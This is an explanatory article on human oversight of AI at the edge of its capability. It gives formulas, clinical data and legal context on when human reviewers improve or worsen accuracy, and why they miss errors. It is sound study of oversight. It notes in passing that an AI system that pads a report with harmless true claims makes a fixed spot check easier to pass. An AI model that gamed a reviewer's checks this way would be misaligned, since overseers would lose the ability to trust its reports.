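# Human-in-the-loop oversight of AI on hard problems: when human checking adds reliability

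## What a human in the loop does, and what counts as the edge of machine capability

A human in the loop is a person whose action is part of how an AI system reaches or releases a result. Examples include a radiologist who confirms a machine's reading of a scan before it enters the patient's record, a programmer who reads machine-written code before it goes live, and a mathematician who tells a program which approach to try next. Organisations usually add this person to make results more reliable, because they expect a person to catch some of the machine's mistakes. Whether that works depends on what the person does, when they do it, and how good the machine already is.

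The question of whether human checking adds reliability matters most at the edge of machine capability, meaning the tasks on which a given system succeeds sometimes but not dependably. Nobody needs to check a calculator's multiplication, and if a system almost always fails, a person may as well do the work from the start. A system at the edge might solve six out of ten problems of a certain kind and write up the four wrong answers as fluently as the six right ones.

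### Check, suggest, complete

A made-up example shows the three things a person can do there. An online shop sometimes charges a customer twice. The shop gives the bug report to an AI agent, a system that carries out a task by taking many actions itself, such as editing files or running programs. The agent drafts a fix that greys out the "pay" button after the first click.

Ana, a developer at the shop, tries the draft, finds that a customer who reloads the page can still pay twice, and rejects it. Her rejection is a check, which is a judgement on an output and can be as simple as a yes or a no. She then tells the agent to leave the button alone and give every order a number, so that the shop's server can refuse a second charge with the same number. This is a suggestion, because the agent still has to turn the idea into working code. The agent nearly succeeds, but it keeps getting the call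 to the payment company's interface wrong. The interface is old and has no public documentation, but Ana has used it for years, so she completes the fix by writing the missing twelve lines herself.

Each role carries a different risk. A careless check can let a faulty fix through or reject a sound one. A poor suggestion can turn the agent away from an approach that would have made progress. When Ana completes the code, her mistakes go into the product, and nobody will find them unless the agent or a colleague reviews her lines.

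The timing of the check also matters. Ana could require the agent to get her approval before every command. It would then do nothing without her consent, but a long job might send her hundreds of small requests, nearly all harmless. She could instead let the agent run while she watches its log, ready to stop it, which works only if she notices trouble in time. Or she could review the finished change the next morning, when she can see how all the parts fit together. But if the fix went live overnight, withdrawing the code won't reverse the charges it has already made.

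### Where the idea of a machine with a human part came from

In the 1980s AI researchers began to call certain problems "AI-complete", by analogy with "NP-complete", the computer science term for problems so general that a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for a huge family of others. Computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 2012 paper *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy* traces the term to Fanya Montalvo and notes that the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, had an entry for it by 1991. According to the entry, solving such a problem presupposes a machine with human-level intelligence, so the problem is "just too hard". Its examples were vision and language understanding at a human level.

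Yampolskiy formalised the slang using an oracle, which in the theory of computation is a black box that answers questions. His "human oracle" can compute anything that any human mind can compute. A problem is AI-complete if this oracle can solve it and a fast procedure can convert every other problem the oracle can solve into that one. He argued that the Turing test, in which a machine must converse like a person, meets both conditions because the examiner can ask any question. The oracle is a generous idealisation because it pools the abilities of everyone alive, while the shop has only Ana. Yampolskiy also described a weaker version that returns the average human decision.

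An engineer can build a system that sends people the parts of a task that they can do and machines cannot. This is human computation, which Edith Law and Luis von Ahn defined in 2009 as "using human effort to perform tasks that computers cannot yet perform". Yampolskiy lists several working examples. Volunteers at Distributed Proofreaders correct the mistakes scanning software makes when converting printed books to text. In interactive evolutionary computation, a program generates candidate designs and people judge their beauty, because nobody has a formula for it. Amazon's Mechanical Turk pays people to do small tasks that its customers believe no program can do.

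The field lacked a way to measure how much of the work in such a system falls to the person until Dafna Shahaf and Eyal Amir supplied one in *Towards a theory of AI completeness* (2007). According to a University of Illinois page on his project, Amir argued that AI research had split hard problems into pieces and solved the pieces in isolation, and so had missed the computational core. The paper proposed a model of computation that includes a human being. This model, the human-assisted Turing machine, is an ordinary idealised computer that can put a question to a person at any step.

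*Toward Theoretical Techniques for Measuring the Use of Human Effort* (Crouser, Franklin and colleagues, 2017) measures the work an algorithm for such a machine requires as a pair, here written ⟨H, M⟩. H is the number of questions the algorithm puts to the person and M is the number of operations the machine performs, both as functions of the size of the input.

A sorting task illustrates the pair. Suppose there are n = 1,000 scanned pages, and the machine can measure how dark the print is on each. Pages darker than some threshold are readable and the rest are not. The machine does not know the threshold, but a person can tell at a glance whether a page is readable. The scanned pages are invented, but the structure of the task comes from Shahaf and Amir, as described in *Balancing Human and Machine Contributions in Human Computation Systems* (Crouser, Ottley and Chang, 2013).

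- The machine alone can sort the pages by darkness and guess a threshold somewhere between the palest and the darkest. That guarantees a correct label for two pages, the ones at the ends.
- The person alone can look at every page. This takes 1,000 judgements, while the machine merely hands over pages and records answers. Both costs grow in proportion to n, so the pair is ⟨O(n), O(n)⟩, where O( ) gives the rate of growth and ignores constant factors.
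- Together, the machine sorts the pages and shows the person the middle one. If it is readable, so is every darker page; if not, every paler page is unreadable too. Either way half the pages now have labels, and the machine moves on to the middle of the other half. Ten questions settle all 1,000 pages. The pair is ⟨O(log n), O(n log n)⟩.

Working together cuts the person's share from 1,000 judgements to ten and raises the machine's from roughly 1,000 steps to roughly 10,000. This is a good trade because a person needs a second or more to judge a page, and a computer can make millions of comparisons in that time. The benefit grows with the number of pages, since a million pages would need only twenty judgements from the person.

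All this assumes that the person is never wrong, but Crouser and his co-authors note that people tire, get bored and make mistakes. Each mistake matters more when the system consults the person less often. Suppose she is right about any page 95 per cent of the time, with each judgement independent of the others. If she labels all 1,000 pages by hand, she gets about 50 wrong. With the ten-question method, she has about a 60 per cent chance (0.95 to the tenth power) of answering all ten correctly, and a wrong answer to the first question can mislabel up to half the pile, though her real doubts would mostly concern pages near the threshold, where a mistake would mislabel few pages. If three people answered each question and the majority decided, the chance of a perfect result would rise to about 93 per cent, but this would take thirty judgements instead of ten and would only work if they did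 not tend to make mistakes on the same pages.

Shahaf and Amir had versions of the model that covered some of this. In the simplest, by Yampolskiy's account, the person answers any question in a fixed time. In others, the time grows with the length of the question, the answer is right only with some probability, or performance depends on the reward. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI oversight, still uses this approach. It represents human judgement as an oracle whose answers vary at random, and treats every answer as independent, even when the machine repeats a question. This assumption makes proofs easier, but a reviewer who overlooks a flaw once may well overlook it again for the same reason.

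### The edge moves

Yampolskiy reports an early definition of a hard AI problem, proposed by von Ahn and colleagues in 2003. Under this definition, a program solves a problem if it answers correctly with at least a certain probability within a certain time. The problem is hard if no current program solves it and the AI community agrees that finding one would be difficult. Yampolskiy found it curious that a vote of experts should decide whether a problem is hard. But because the definition refers to current programs, it recognizes that the same problem may be hard one year and easy a few years later, which a list of "human" tasks cannot do.

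Translation is the standard case. In 2012, Yampolskiy listed it among the strong candidates for AI-completeness, reasoning that a translator must understand what the text is about. Machines now translate ordinary text in seconds without human help. Translation may never have needed all of human intelligence, or machines may have acquired more of it than researchers expected, but the explanation makes little difference to someone deciding whether to hire a checker. Programming has changed in a similar way. In 2012, no program could turn a plain-language description into working software outside narrow domains, but AI agents now do it every day. In 2026, AI systems also proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades.

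Older attempts to divide work between humans and machines have also become outdated. In 1951 Paul Fitts published a list of what each does better. He listed storing large amounts of information as a human strength, which Crouser and colleagues already called outdated in 2013. A result about human help therefore applies only to a particular task, system and date. For example, an experiment in which people improved a weak machine translator's output is no evidence that they would improve a strong one's.

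*Quo Vadis, HCOMP?* (2025), a review of twelve years of research on human computation, records the concern that crowdworkers increasingly use automated tools for their tasks. A company that pays for a human judgement may therefore be getting a second machine's output, submitted as a person's work.

### Three baselines

To find out what a person adds, a study has to measure how well the person does alone, how well the AI does alone, and how well they do together, all on the same kind of task. Suppose that out of 100 bugs, Ana fixes 70 by herself, the agent fixes 80 by itself, and the two together fix 76. This is called augmentation because Ana does better with the agent than without it, even though the agent would have fixed more bugs by itself. If the two together had fixed 88, more than either fixed alone, the result would be called complementarity.

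A study that leaves out a baseline can easily mislead. A manager who saw only Ana's 70 and the joint 76 would conclude that the partnership works, while one who saw only the agent's 80 and the joint 76 would conclude that it does harm and miss that Ana does better with the agent than without it. A hospital or firm that must keep a person in charge, by law or for lack of trust, may reasonably care most about augmentation. But if the aim is the most reliable result and the machine could run by itself, accuracy justifies including a person only if there is complementarity.

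The omission dates back to at least 2013, when Crouser and colleagues complained that designers had put time and money into joint systems for problems that a human or a machine alone might have solved better. One definition of human computation they quote, from Alexander Quinn and Benjamin Bederson, is even stricter than complementarity because it requires people and computers together to solve problems that neither could solve alone.

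### Automation bias and automation complacency

A person can make joint results worse than the machine's own by overruling it when it is right, or fail to improve on the machine's results by accepting its answer when it is wrong. Two terms describe the second failure, and writers often treat them as the same.

Automation bias means following a machine's advice despite evidence against it, or overlooking evidence of a problem because the machine didn't flag it. For example, suppose Ana sees a test fail, and the AI agent's note attributes the failure to an outdated test. She relies on the note and approves the agent's fix, although reading the test for a minute would have shown her that it was sound.

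Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of a machine that has usually been right. After two hundred good fixes, Ana stops opening the test results, so when a test fails, she does not see it. Her inattention develops over weeks and can go a long time without doing any damage, because the machine keeps being right. Complacency can lead to automation bias, since a person who has stopped looking will miss whatever the machine does not point out. Still, researchers have to look for bias in the decisions people make with contrary evidence available, and for complacency in how often and how closely people check. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge warned in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) that people make poor monitors of machines that seldom fail.

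### What European law requires

The consolidated text of the European Union's AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use, with measures proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, interpret its output, override or reverse a result, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

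So the article covers all three points at which Ana could have stepped in: approval beforehand, monitoring with a stop button, and reversal afterwards. It doesn't specify how many errors the overseer must catch. Its only requirement on automation bias is that the system be supplied in a form that lets users remain aware of the tendency, and awareness may not be enough. The legal study *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

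These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment, education and biometrics, and 2 August 2028 for those built into products under EU safety law. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, according to the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*. Article 14 is in Section 2, so as of December 2026 no provider has to comply with it yet.

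## Theory: when a second check lowers the error rate

The AI Act provides for human overrides. Whether they improve the results depends on how often the AI is right, how many of its errors the person notices, how many correct answers she rejects by mistake, and what happens to the answers she rejects. The effect on the error rate has to be calculated differently for repairs and filters. Her check is a repair if she can replace a rejected answer with her own, and a filter if the problem is too hard for her and she can only discard the answer and wait for another one.

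### Repair: the person redoes what she rejects

Suppose Ana, the developer from the online shop, reviews an AI agent's bug fixes. The agent is right with probability a. Ana flags a share d of the wrong fixes (her detection rate) and a share f of the right ones (her false-alarm rate). She rewrites every fix she flags, and her rewrite is right with probability h.

Ana does harm when she flags a right fix and then gets the rewrite wrong, which happens with probability a·f·(1 − h). She does good when she flags a wrong fix and gets the rewrite right, which happens with probability (1 − a)·d·h. So

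final accuracy = a − a·f·(1 − h) + (1 − a)·d·h

and her review helps only if (1 − a)·d·h is larger than a·f·(1 − h).

Suppose a reviewer catches 70 per cent of wrong fixes, wrongly flags 10 per cent of correct ones, and gets 60 per cent of her rewrites right. She checks 1,000 fixes from an agent that is right 60 per cent of the time. She flags 280 of the 400 wrong fixes and repairs 168 of them. She also flags 60 of the 600 correct fixes and gets 24 of them wrong when she rewrites them. After her review, 744 fixes are correct, up from 600.

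Suppose Ana now checks 1,000 fixes from an agent that is right 98 per cent of the time. She flags 14 of the 20 wrong fixes and repairs about 8. But she also flags 98 of the 980 right ones and spoils about 39, so accuracy falls from 98 per cent to about 94.9. She is as careful and skilled as before, but at these rates her checking lowers accuracy once the agent is right more than about 91.3 per cent of the time.

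The condition is easier to interpret in terms of odds. Review helps if

a/(1 − a) < (d/f) × h/(1 − h)

The left side is the odds that the agent is right, and h/(1 − h) is the odds that Ana's rewrite is right. The ratio d/f measures how well her flags separate bad fixes from good ones. If she flagged at random, d would equal f, and she could help only if she were better at fixing bugs than the agent. Her ratio is 7 and her own odds are 1.5 to 1, so she can improve the work of an agent that is better than she is, as long as its odds of being right are below 10.5 to 1.

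Reducing false alarms can help more than catching more errors. If Ana caught every error but kept her false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, her break-even point would rise from 91.3 to about 93.8 per cent. If she still missed 30 per cent of errors but halved her false-alarm rate, it would rise to about 95.5 per cent.

All this assumes that h is the same for every flagged fix, which is unlikely. The bugs the agent fails to fix may be hard for Ana too, while the sound fixes she flags may be for easy bugs that she would also get right. If she succeeds on 40 per cent of the hard bugs and 90 per cent of the easy ones, break-even rises to about 96.6 per cent. But she may have flagged a sound fix because she misunderstood the bug, and then her rewrite will probably reflect the same misunderstanding. If she succeeds on only 20 per cent of the bugs whose sound fixes she flags, and still on 60 per cent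 of those the agent fails to fix, break-even drops to 84 per cent.

### What clinical counts show about the two rates

On a yes-or-no question, rejecting the machine's answer means giving the opposite one, so every flag on a wrong answer corrects it and every flag on a right answer makes it wrong. The condition for the person to help simplifies to (1 − a)·d > a·f, meaning that corrections must outnumber harmful overrides. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove that a pair is more accurate than either member alone exactly when the person's corrections outnumber the harmful overrides, provided that the AI is the more accurate member and the final decision never departs from an answer on which both agree.

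They then examined data from seven clinical studies. In each, clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI system's diagnosis, and made a final decision. In three of the seven, the clinicians and AI together did better than either alone. The published counts are enough to calculate d and f, and two of the studies make a useful comparison.

| | Knee MRI scans (simulated AI) | Colonoscopy videos (real AI tool) |
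|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 80% right | 73% right |
| Clinicians alone | 76% right | 77% right |
| AI errors corrected | 203 of 306 (66%) | 1,199 of 2,865 (42%) |
| Right AI answers overturned | 249 of 1,242 (20%) | 424 of 7,715 (5%) |
| Clinicians with AI | 77% right | 80% right |

The radiologists caught a much larger share of the machine's errors than the endoscopists did, but they overturned so many correct answers that the results were worse than the machine's alone. If they had caught errors and overturned correct answers at the endoscopists' rates, the knee system's accuracy would have risen from 80 per cent to about 84.

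Campagner and colleagues call the failures a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. The knee study fits that explanation poorly, because its radiologists overrode the AI hundreds of times. The loss can occur without any discouragement, because a more accurate AI leaves fewer errors to correct and more right answers that people can wrongly change.

*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports the same pattern. Participants judged whether statements were deceptive with help from a lie detector that was right 90 per cent of the time, but they were right only 76 per cent of the time. They must have overturned about 16 per cent of its correct verdicts if they caught none of its errors, and about 27 per cent if they caught all of them.

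A detection rate therefore means little without the false-alarm rate. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that a checker who rejected everything would detect every error.

The detection rate also depends on which errors the person has to catch. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, showed 801 untrained volunteers pairs of photographs and asked whether both showed the same person. Some pairs showed two strangers whom a commercial face-recognition program would wrongly match. At a loose setting, where the program wrongly matches between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 pairs of strangers, the volunteers missed 8.5 per cent of its false matches. At a strict setting, where it wrongly matches between one in 100,000 and one in a million, they missed 21 per cent. The volunteers never saw the program's results,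 so they cannot have been deferring to it. The strict setting removes the false matches that are easy to spot and leaves pairs of strangers who look alike.

The volunteers also failed to recognise about a third of the genuine matches. That figure probably overstates their usual false-alarm rate, because the researchers chose the genuine pairs that the programs rated least similar and counted "I am not sure" as a rejection.

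Improving the machine thus raises a in the repair formula, and it may also lower d even before the reviewer loses any vigilance or skill.

### Filter: the person can only approve or reject

Many problems at the edge of machine capability are ones the reviewer could not solve herself. Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 candidate proofs of a difficult theorem, of which 50 are correct, and a mathematician who has no proof of her own reads them all. A correct proof gets past her with probability 1 − f and a wrong one with probability 1 − d. Her approval therefore multiplies the odds that a proof is correct:

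odds after approval = odds before × (1 − f)/(1 − d)

Suppose a human reviewer checks 1,000 AI-generated proofs, of which 50 are correct. If she catches 70 per cent of the wrong proofs and wrongly rejects 10 per cent of the correct ones, she approves 45 correct proofs and 285 wrong ones, so only about 14 per cent of the proofs she approves are correct. If she catches 99 per cent of the wrong proofs, she still approves the 45 correct ones but only nine or ten wrong ones, so about 83 per cent of the proofs she approves are correct.

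Ana's 70 per cent detection rate was enough to make her valuable to a weak agent, but here most of the candidates she approves are wrong. On a hard problem, wrong candidates vastly outnumber correct ones, so even if she misses only a small share of them, they can outnumber the correct ones she approves. The table shows the detection rate she needs for 90 per cent of the candidates she approves to be correct, with a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent throughout.

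| Correct candidates | Detection rate she needs |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 90% |
| 1 in 20 | 99.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.99% |

False alarms do a lot of damage in a repair, but they hardly affect the quality of what a filter approves. Removing them all would raise the share of approved candidates that are correct from 14 per cent to only about 15. False alarms also make the filter discard correct candidates, which matters if the system produces few of them.

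*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* models a check as a noisy measurement of whether an error is present. The model adds up the evidence from what is known beforehand, from each step of human inspection and from any automated checker. It gives a rough estimate of how much more evidence a mathematician needs to catch 99 per cent of errors instead of 70 per cent. If the noise follows a normal distribution and false alarms stay at 10 per cent, the mathematician needs about four times as much. That could mean four times as many inspection steps, provided each step adds new information.

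### More candidates and more judges

Generating more candidate answers makes an automated verifier more likely to accept one, but doesn't make an accepted answer more likely to be correct. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives this result for cases where the verifier, such as a set of software tests or a language model acting as judge, picks the answer to submit. The chance that an accepted answer is correct stays at the level set by the filter formula. On a set of mathematics problems, the small 2024 model Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced a correct answer to 98 per cent of them given enough attempts, but its most common answer was right only about 43 per cent of the time.

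*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) finds that when wrong code that passes its tests is penalized, the benefit of letting a model try again soon shrinks and can turn negative. The model solves the easy tasks in its first few attempts, and on the hard tasks that remain, code that passes is more likely to be wrong. Repeated attempts therefore cannot raise a weak model to the level of a strong one unless the tests are very good.

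Another remedy is to ask more judges and go with the majority, which works well if the judges err independently. Suppose half the candidates are correct, and each judge accepts 90 per cent of the correct ones and about 27 per cent of the wrong ones. With one judge, 77 per cent of accepted answers are correct. With three independent judges, about 85 per cent are, and the share approaches 100 per cent as more judges are added.

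Suppose instead that the 27 per cent arises because two thirds of the wrong answers fool nobody, while the remaining third are so plausible that each judge accepts them 80 per cent of the time. One judge still gives 77 per cent, but three give 76.5, and an unlimited number would give 75. Majority voting amplifies whatever most judges believe, including their shared mistakes. Iyengar shows that it reduces reliability exactly when it raises the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of right ones. Real language-model judges met this condition on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, where a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight judges, but not on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. These judges are older models, but the condition applies equally to a panel of people who trained in the same place and share the same blind spots.

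### Long outputs and a fixed number of checks

So far we have assumed that the reviewer reads everything. But AI systems can now write reports faster than anyone can check them, and a reviewer with an hour may have time to check only five claims, whether the report contains ten or eighty. In *More Claims, Less Evidence*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) ask how much confidence a report deserves after it passes such a spot check.

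In one model, a report is equally likely to be clean or to contain a fixed number of false claims, two in this example. The reviewer picks claims at random and never misjudges one. If she checks five of ten claims and finds nothing wrong, the chance that the report is clean rises from 50 to about 82 per cent. If she checks five of eighty and finds nothing wrong, it rises only to about 53 per cent, because a report with two false claims would pass that check about 88 per cent of the time.

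To be at least 80 per cent confident, she has to check 5 claims of 10 but 40 of 80. For 90 per cent, she needs to check 7 of 10 or 53 of 80. The number of checks needed grows roughly in proportion to the length of the report. An AI system that pads a report with true and harmless statements therefore makes it more likely to pass, even though passing is then weaker evidence that the report is sound. Padding has a milder effect if the number of errors grows with the length. When a fifth of all claims in a bad report are false, confidence after five checks falls only from about 82 per cent for ten claims to 76 per cent for eighty.

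Bańka and Chudziak confirmed these figures with claims from two fact-checking datasets, but they used the datasets' own labels as a perfect checker, so the experiment tests little beyond the arithmetic. Real reviewers make mistakes. If a reviewer recognised only 70 per cent of the false claims she checked, and raised no false alarms, finding no errors in five claims out of ten would give about 71 per cent confidence instead of 82. However, an expert who knows where such reports usually go wrong can do better than the model by choosing which claims to check instead of picking them at random, as long as the errors are where she expects.

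### Why two good judges can make a bad pair

The repair formula takes Ana's flags as given. In practice she must decide, case by case, whether to trust the machine or herself. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that no rule for deciding by confidence is safe, including the natural one of following whichever of the two is surer. Under that rule, Ana would follow the machine if it were 80 per cent sure and she were 75 per cent sure of the opposite.

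Peng and colleagues consider a yes-or-no question on which two or more parties each state a probability. They assume that every party is calibrated, meaning that of the cases to which it gives a probability of 80 per cent, for example, exactly 80 per cent turn out positive. This assumption is generous, since people and machines are often overconfident. A collaboration rule takes the stated probabilities and returns a yes or a no. Peng and colleagues call a rule reliable if it is never less accurate than the least accurate party, which is a much weaker requirement than complementarity. They prove that a reliable rule must always follow the same party, except perhaps when another party is completely certain.

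An example modeled on their proof shows why. A doctor and an AI system assess 32 patients for an illness, and the clinic follows whichever is more confident.

| Patients | Truth | Doctor's probability of illness | AI's probability of illness | Clinic's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | healthy | 25% | 80% | ill (wrong) |
| 1 | ill | 25% | 100% | ill |
| 12 | ill | 100% | 80% | ill |
| 3 | healthy | 80% | 25% | ill (wrong) |
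| 1 | ill | 100% | 25% | ill |
| 12 | ill | 80% | 100% | ill |

The doctor and the AI are both perfectly calibrated. The doctor gives a 25 per cent probability of illness to four patients, one of whom is ill, and 80 per cent to fifteen patients, twelve of whom are ill. The same holds for the AI. Each alone gets 28 of the 32 patients right, but the clinic gets only 26 right. Averaging the two probabilities would produce the same six mistakes.

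The three healthy patients at the top cause the problem. The AI's estimate of 80 per cent is accurate on average, but it is badly wrong for patients to whom the doctor gives 25 per cent. Calibration describes each party's record separately, so it gives no information about cases where they disagree.

The general proof works the same way. If a rule does not always follow the doctor, it contradicts her on some pair of probabilities. One can then construct a group of patients, like the first sixteen here, in which that pair arises only where the doctor is right and the rule is wrong, while the AI does no worse than the rule. If the rule also sometimes contradicts the AI, one can construct a second group with the roles of the doctor and the AI swapped. When the two groups are combined, the rule makes more errors than either the doctor or the AI.

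The exception is when a calibrated party gives a probability of exactly 0 or 100 per cent. Nothing the other party knows can make that answer wrong, so following it is always safe, which isn't true at 95 per cent. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest that one party make the decisions and the other override only obvious errors. In the repair formula, such an overrider has a false-alarm rate of zero, so she can do no harm however few errors she catches.

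The theorem shows that a rule must fail in some situation, not that it fails in most. It applies only to accuracy on yes-or-no questions. If the aim is to keep the squared error of a forecast small, averaging the probabilities is guaranteed to do at least as well as the worse party. The theorem also covers only rules that use nothing but the stated probabilities, whereas a doctor who looks at the scan again after a disagreement has more information. In the psychologist Paul Meehl's classic "broken leg" example, which Campagner and colleagues take up, a formula may predict a person's habits very well, but someone who knows that the person has just broken a leg should overrule it.

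Peng and colleagues identify two conditions under which collaboration comes with guarantees. One is independence, which lets a majority of fairly good judges beat any one of them (Condorcet's jury theorem). The other is data on how the parties behave jointly. A record of the 32 patients would show that the combination of 25 and 80 per cent always means a healthy patient, and a rule that used this fact would get all 32 right.

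### How much independence is enough

Nobody can guarantee that a person and a machine err independently, so in practice we need to know how much their errors may overlap. The usual measure is the error correlation, which is 0 if a mistake by one doesn't change the likelihood of a mistake by the other, and 1 if they always fail on the same cases.

Correlation between the checker's errors and the AI's lowers her detection rate. Suppose a doctor and an AI system are each right 80 per cent of the time, and the doctor spots the AI's errors by comparing its answers with her own. She has the right answer for 80 per cent of the cases the AI gets wrong if their errors are independent, but for only 48 per cent if the error correlation is 0.4.

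Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* that a human-AI pair can be more accurate than its better member only if the correlation between their errors is below a critical value, ρ*. For two equally accurate judges, ρ* is approximately equal to their accuracy. The result covers any rule that combines the two parties' answers and confidence levels, but not discussions in which they come up with a new answer. It assumes that each party's evidence follows a normal distribution with the same spread whichever answer is true, and that both parties perform near chance (50 per cent on a yes-or-no question).

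That last assumption severely limits its use. Their fuller formula gives a²/(1 − a) for equal judges, which equals 0.5 when both are right half the time, as in the simple version. At 60 per cent accuracy it gives 0.9. Above about 62 per cent it exceeds 1, so no correlation is high enough to rule out a gain. Yet Guo and colleagues apply ρ* ≈ a to two radiologists who are each right 75 per cent of the time, and conclude that an error correlation of 0.8 would make any gain impossible. They also write that nearly perfect judges need a correlation near zero, although the threshold ρ* ≈ a rises towards 1 as judges improve. They concede in a footnote that the threshold for accurate judges depends on other quantities, and leave the derivation to an extended version.

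An earlier model contradicts the threshold for equal judges. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) treats each judge's evidence as a noisy signal of the truth and lets the noise be correlated. Ideally combining two equally good judges strengthens the signal by a factor of √(2/(1 + ρ)), where ρ is the correlation between the signals rather than between the final errors. The pair therefore does better than either judge alone at every correlation below 1, though the gain shrinks gradually as the correlation rises. On a yes-or-no question, two judges who are each right 75 per cent of the time would together reach 83 per cent with uncorrelated signals, 79 per cent at a correlation of 0.4, 77 per cent at 0.7 and barely more than 75 per cent at 0.95.

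Steyvers and colleagues estimated these correlations by having 145 people and five image-recognition programs of the 2010s classify the same distorted photographs. The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a program, and about 0.7 between two people. A program could therefore give a more useful second opinion than another person, even if it was somewhat less accurate.

When the judges differ in strength, the weaker one adds nothing in the model if the correlation equals the ratio of the weaker signal to the stronger. Suppose an AI is right 90 per cent of the time and a person's signal is half as strong, which makes her right about 74 per cent of the time. An ideal combination of the two would be right 92.4 per cent of the time if their signals were uncorrelated, 90.1 per cent at a correlation of 0.4, and exactly 90 per cent at 0.5. These are upper limits, since a real person would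 have to give the machine's answer and her own precisely the right weights to reach them.

Guo and colleagues did find the expected pattern in the same photographs. Pairs below their threshold gained 4.2 percentage points on average over the better member, and pairs above it gained 0.3, which could be due to chance. This is good evidence that overlapping errors reduce what a pair can gain. It does not validate the specific threshold, ρ* ≈ a, and a hospital should not use it to decide whether its doctors and its software can help each other.

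Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, consider a forecaster who does not know exactly how good an AI is and wants to be sure that using its forecast will not make her own worse. If she knew exactly how the AI's forecasts relate to the truth, any new information in them would help her. If she knows only that the relation has some minimum strength, she can guarantee an improvement when her errors and the AI's are uncorrelated or tend in opposite directions. When the errors tend in the same direction, the guarantee holds only if the overlap is small compared with that minimum strength and the noise in her own forecasts, so she can accept more overlap if the AI is stronger or her own forecasts are noisier. In real forecasting data, Byun and Wilder found that people's errors and those of language models go in the same direction. Telling a model to concentrate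 on what others might have missed reduced the overlap but did not reliably remove it.

The overlap may also grow as machines improve. *Hybrid Predictive Ensembles* (2021) argues that AI systems with more data will take in more of what people base their predictions on, making their predictions both more accurate and more like people's. The best weight for the human forecast then falls, except in unusual cases, such as a pandemic, for which past data are a poor guide. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) similarly finds that once the AI is precise enough, it does better alone than with a person who overlooks the correlation and counts shared evidence twice. These models offer one explanation of why people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024).

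### Learning whom to ask

Researchers can use joint data, the other condition that Peng and colleagues identify, to estimate the correlation and weight each judgement accordingly, as *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* does with people and language models. They can also use it to decide who should answer each case, an approach that David Madras and colleagues introduced in 2018 as learning to defer. A program called a rejector either lets the AI answer a case or passes it to a person. Online platforms use a similar arrangement when software removes obviously forbidden posts and sends doubtful ones to human moderators.

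According to Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, the best rule is for the rejector to pass a case to the person when she is more likely than the AI to be right about it. Unlike Ana, who looks at every case, the person then sees only those she is likely to judge better than the AI, and cannot introduce errors into the others. But to identify those cases, the rejector needs a record of cases that both she and the AI have judged and whose true answers are known.

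*Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses such a record to reduce the cost of testing, for example, whether a high enough share of AI-written programs is correct. The method can send each program to a cheap AI judge, to a human expert, or to the AI first and then, depending on its verdict, to the expert. Testing stops once the evidence is strong enough. In simulations, the method cost up to 39 per cent less than the cheaper of using only people or only AI. The savings were largest when human review was neither very cheap nor very expensive. The method treats the expert's answer as the truth, so it cannot help where the expert is often wrong.

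Deferral has a limit that more data cannot remove. A person is often worth asking because she knows something the system does not, but the rejector lacks that information too, so it cannot identify the cases where she has it. Suppose an AI system is right about a certain kind of scan 80 per cent of the time. A doctor is right 95 per cent of the time on her own patients, whom she has treated for years, and 60 per cent of the time on others, and half the patients are hers. The rejector receives only the scan. Its records show that the doctor is right 77.5 per cent of the time on such scans, so it never defers to her, and accuracy stays at 80 per cent. If the doctor could choose to judge her own patients' scans and leave the rest to the system, accuracy would be 87.5 per cent.

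## Theory: why better machines can leave weaker human checkers

The formulas for repairs and filters treat the reviewer's detection rate as fixed. In practice, the share of errors she catches depends on how hard she looks and how well she has kept up her skills. Both can decline as the machine improves, so a more accurate machine may end up with a weaker reviewer.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes this problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge observed that a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable automates everything he can. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not automate, and must also monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails.

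An experienced operator adjusts a process with a few well-timed actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching an automatic controller may perform like a beginner when she takes over. She also takes over only when something has gone wrong and the job demands more skill than usual. Her knowledge of how the plant behaves fades too, because people remember best what they use often. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants depended on skills their operators had learned under manual control, which the next generation would never acquire.

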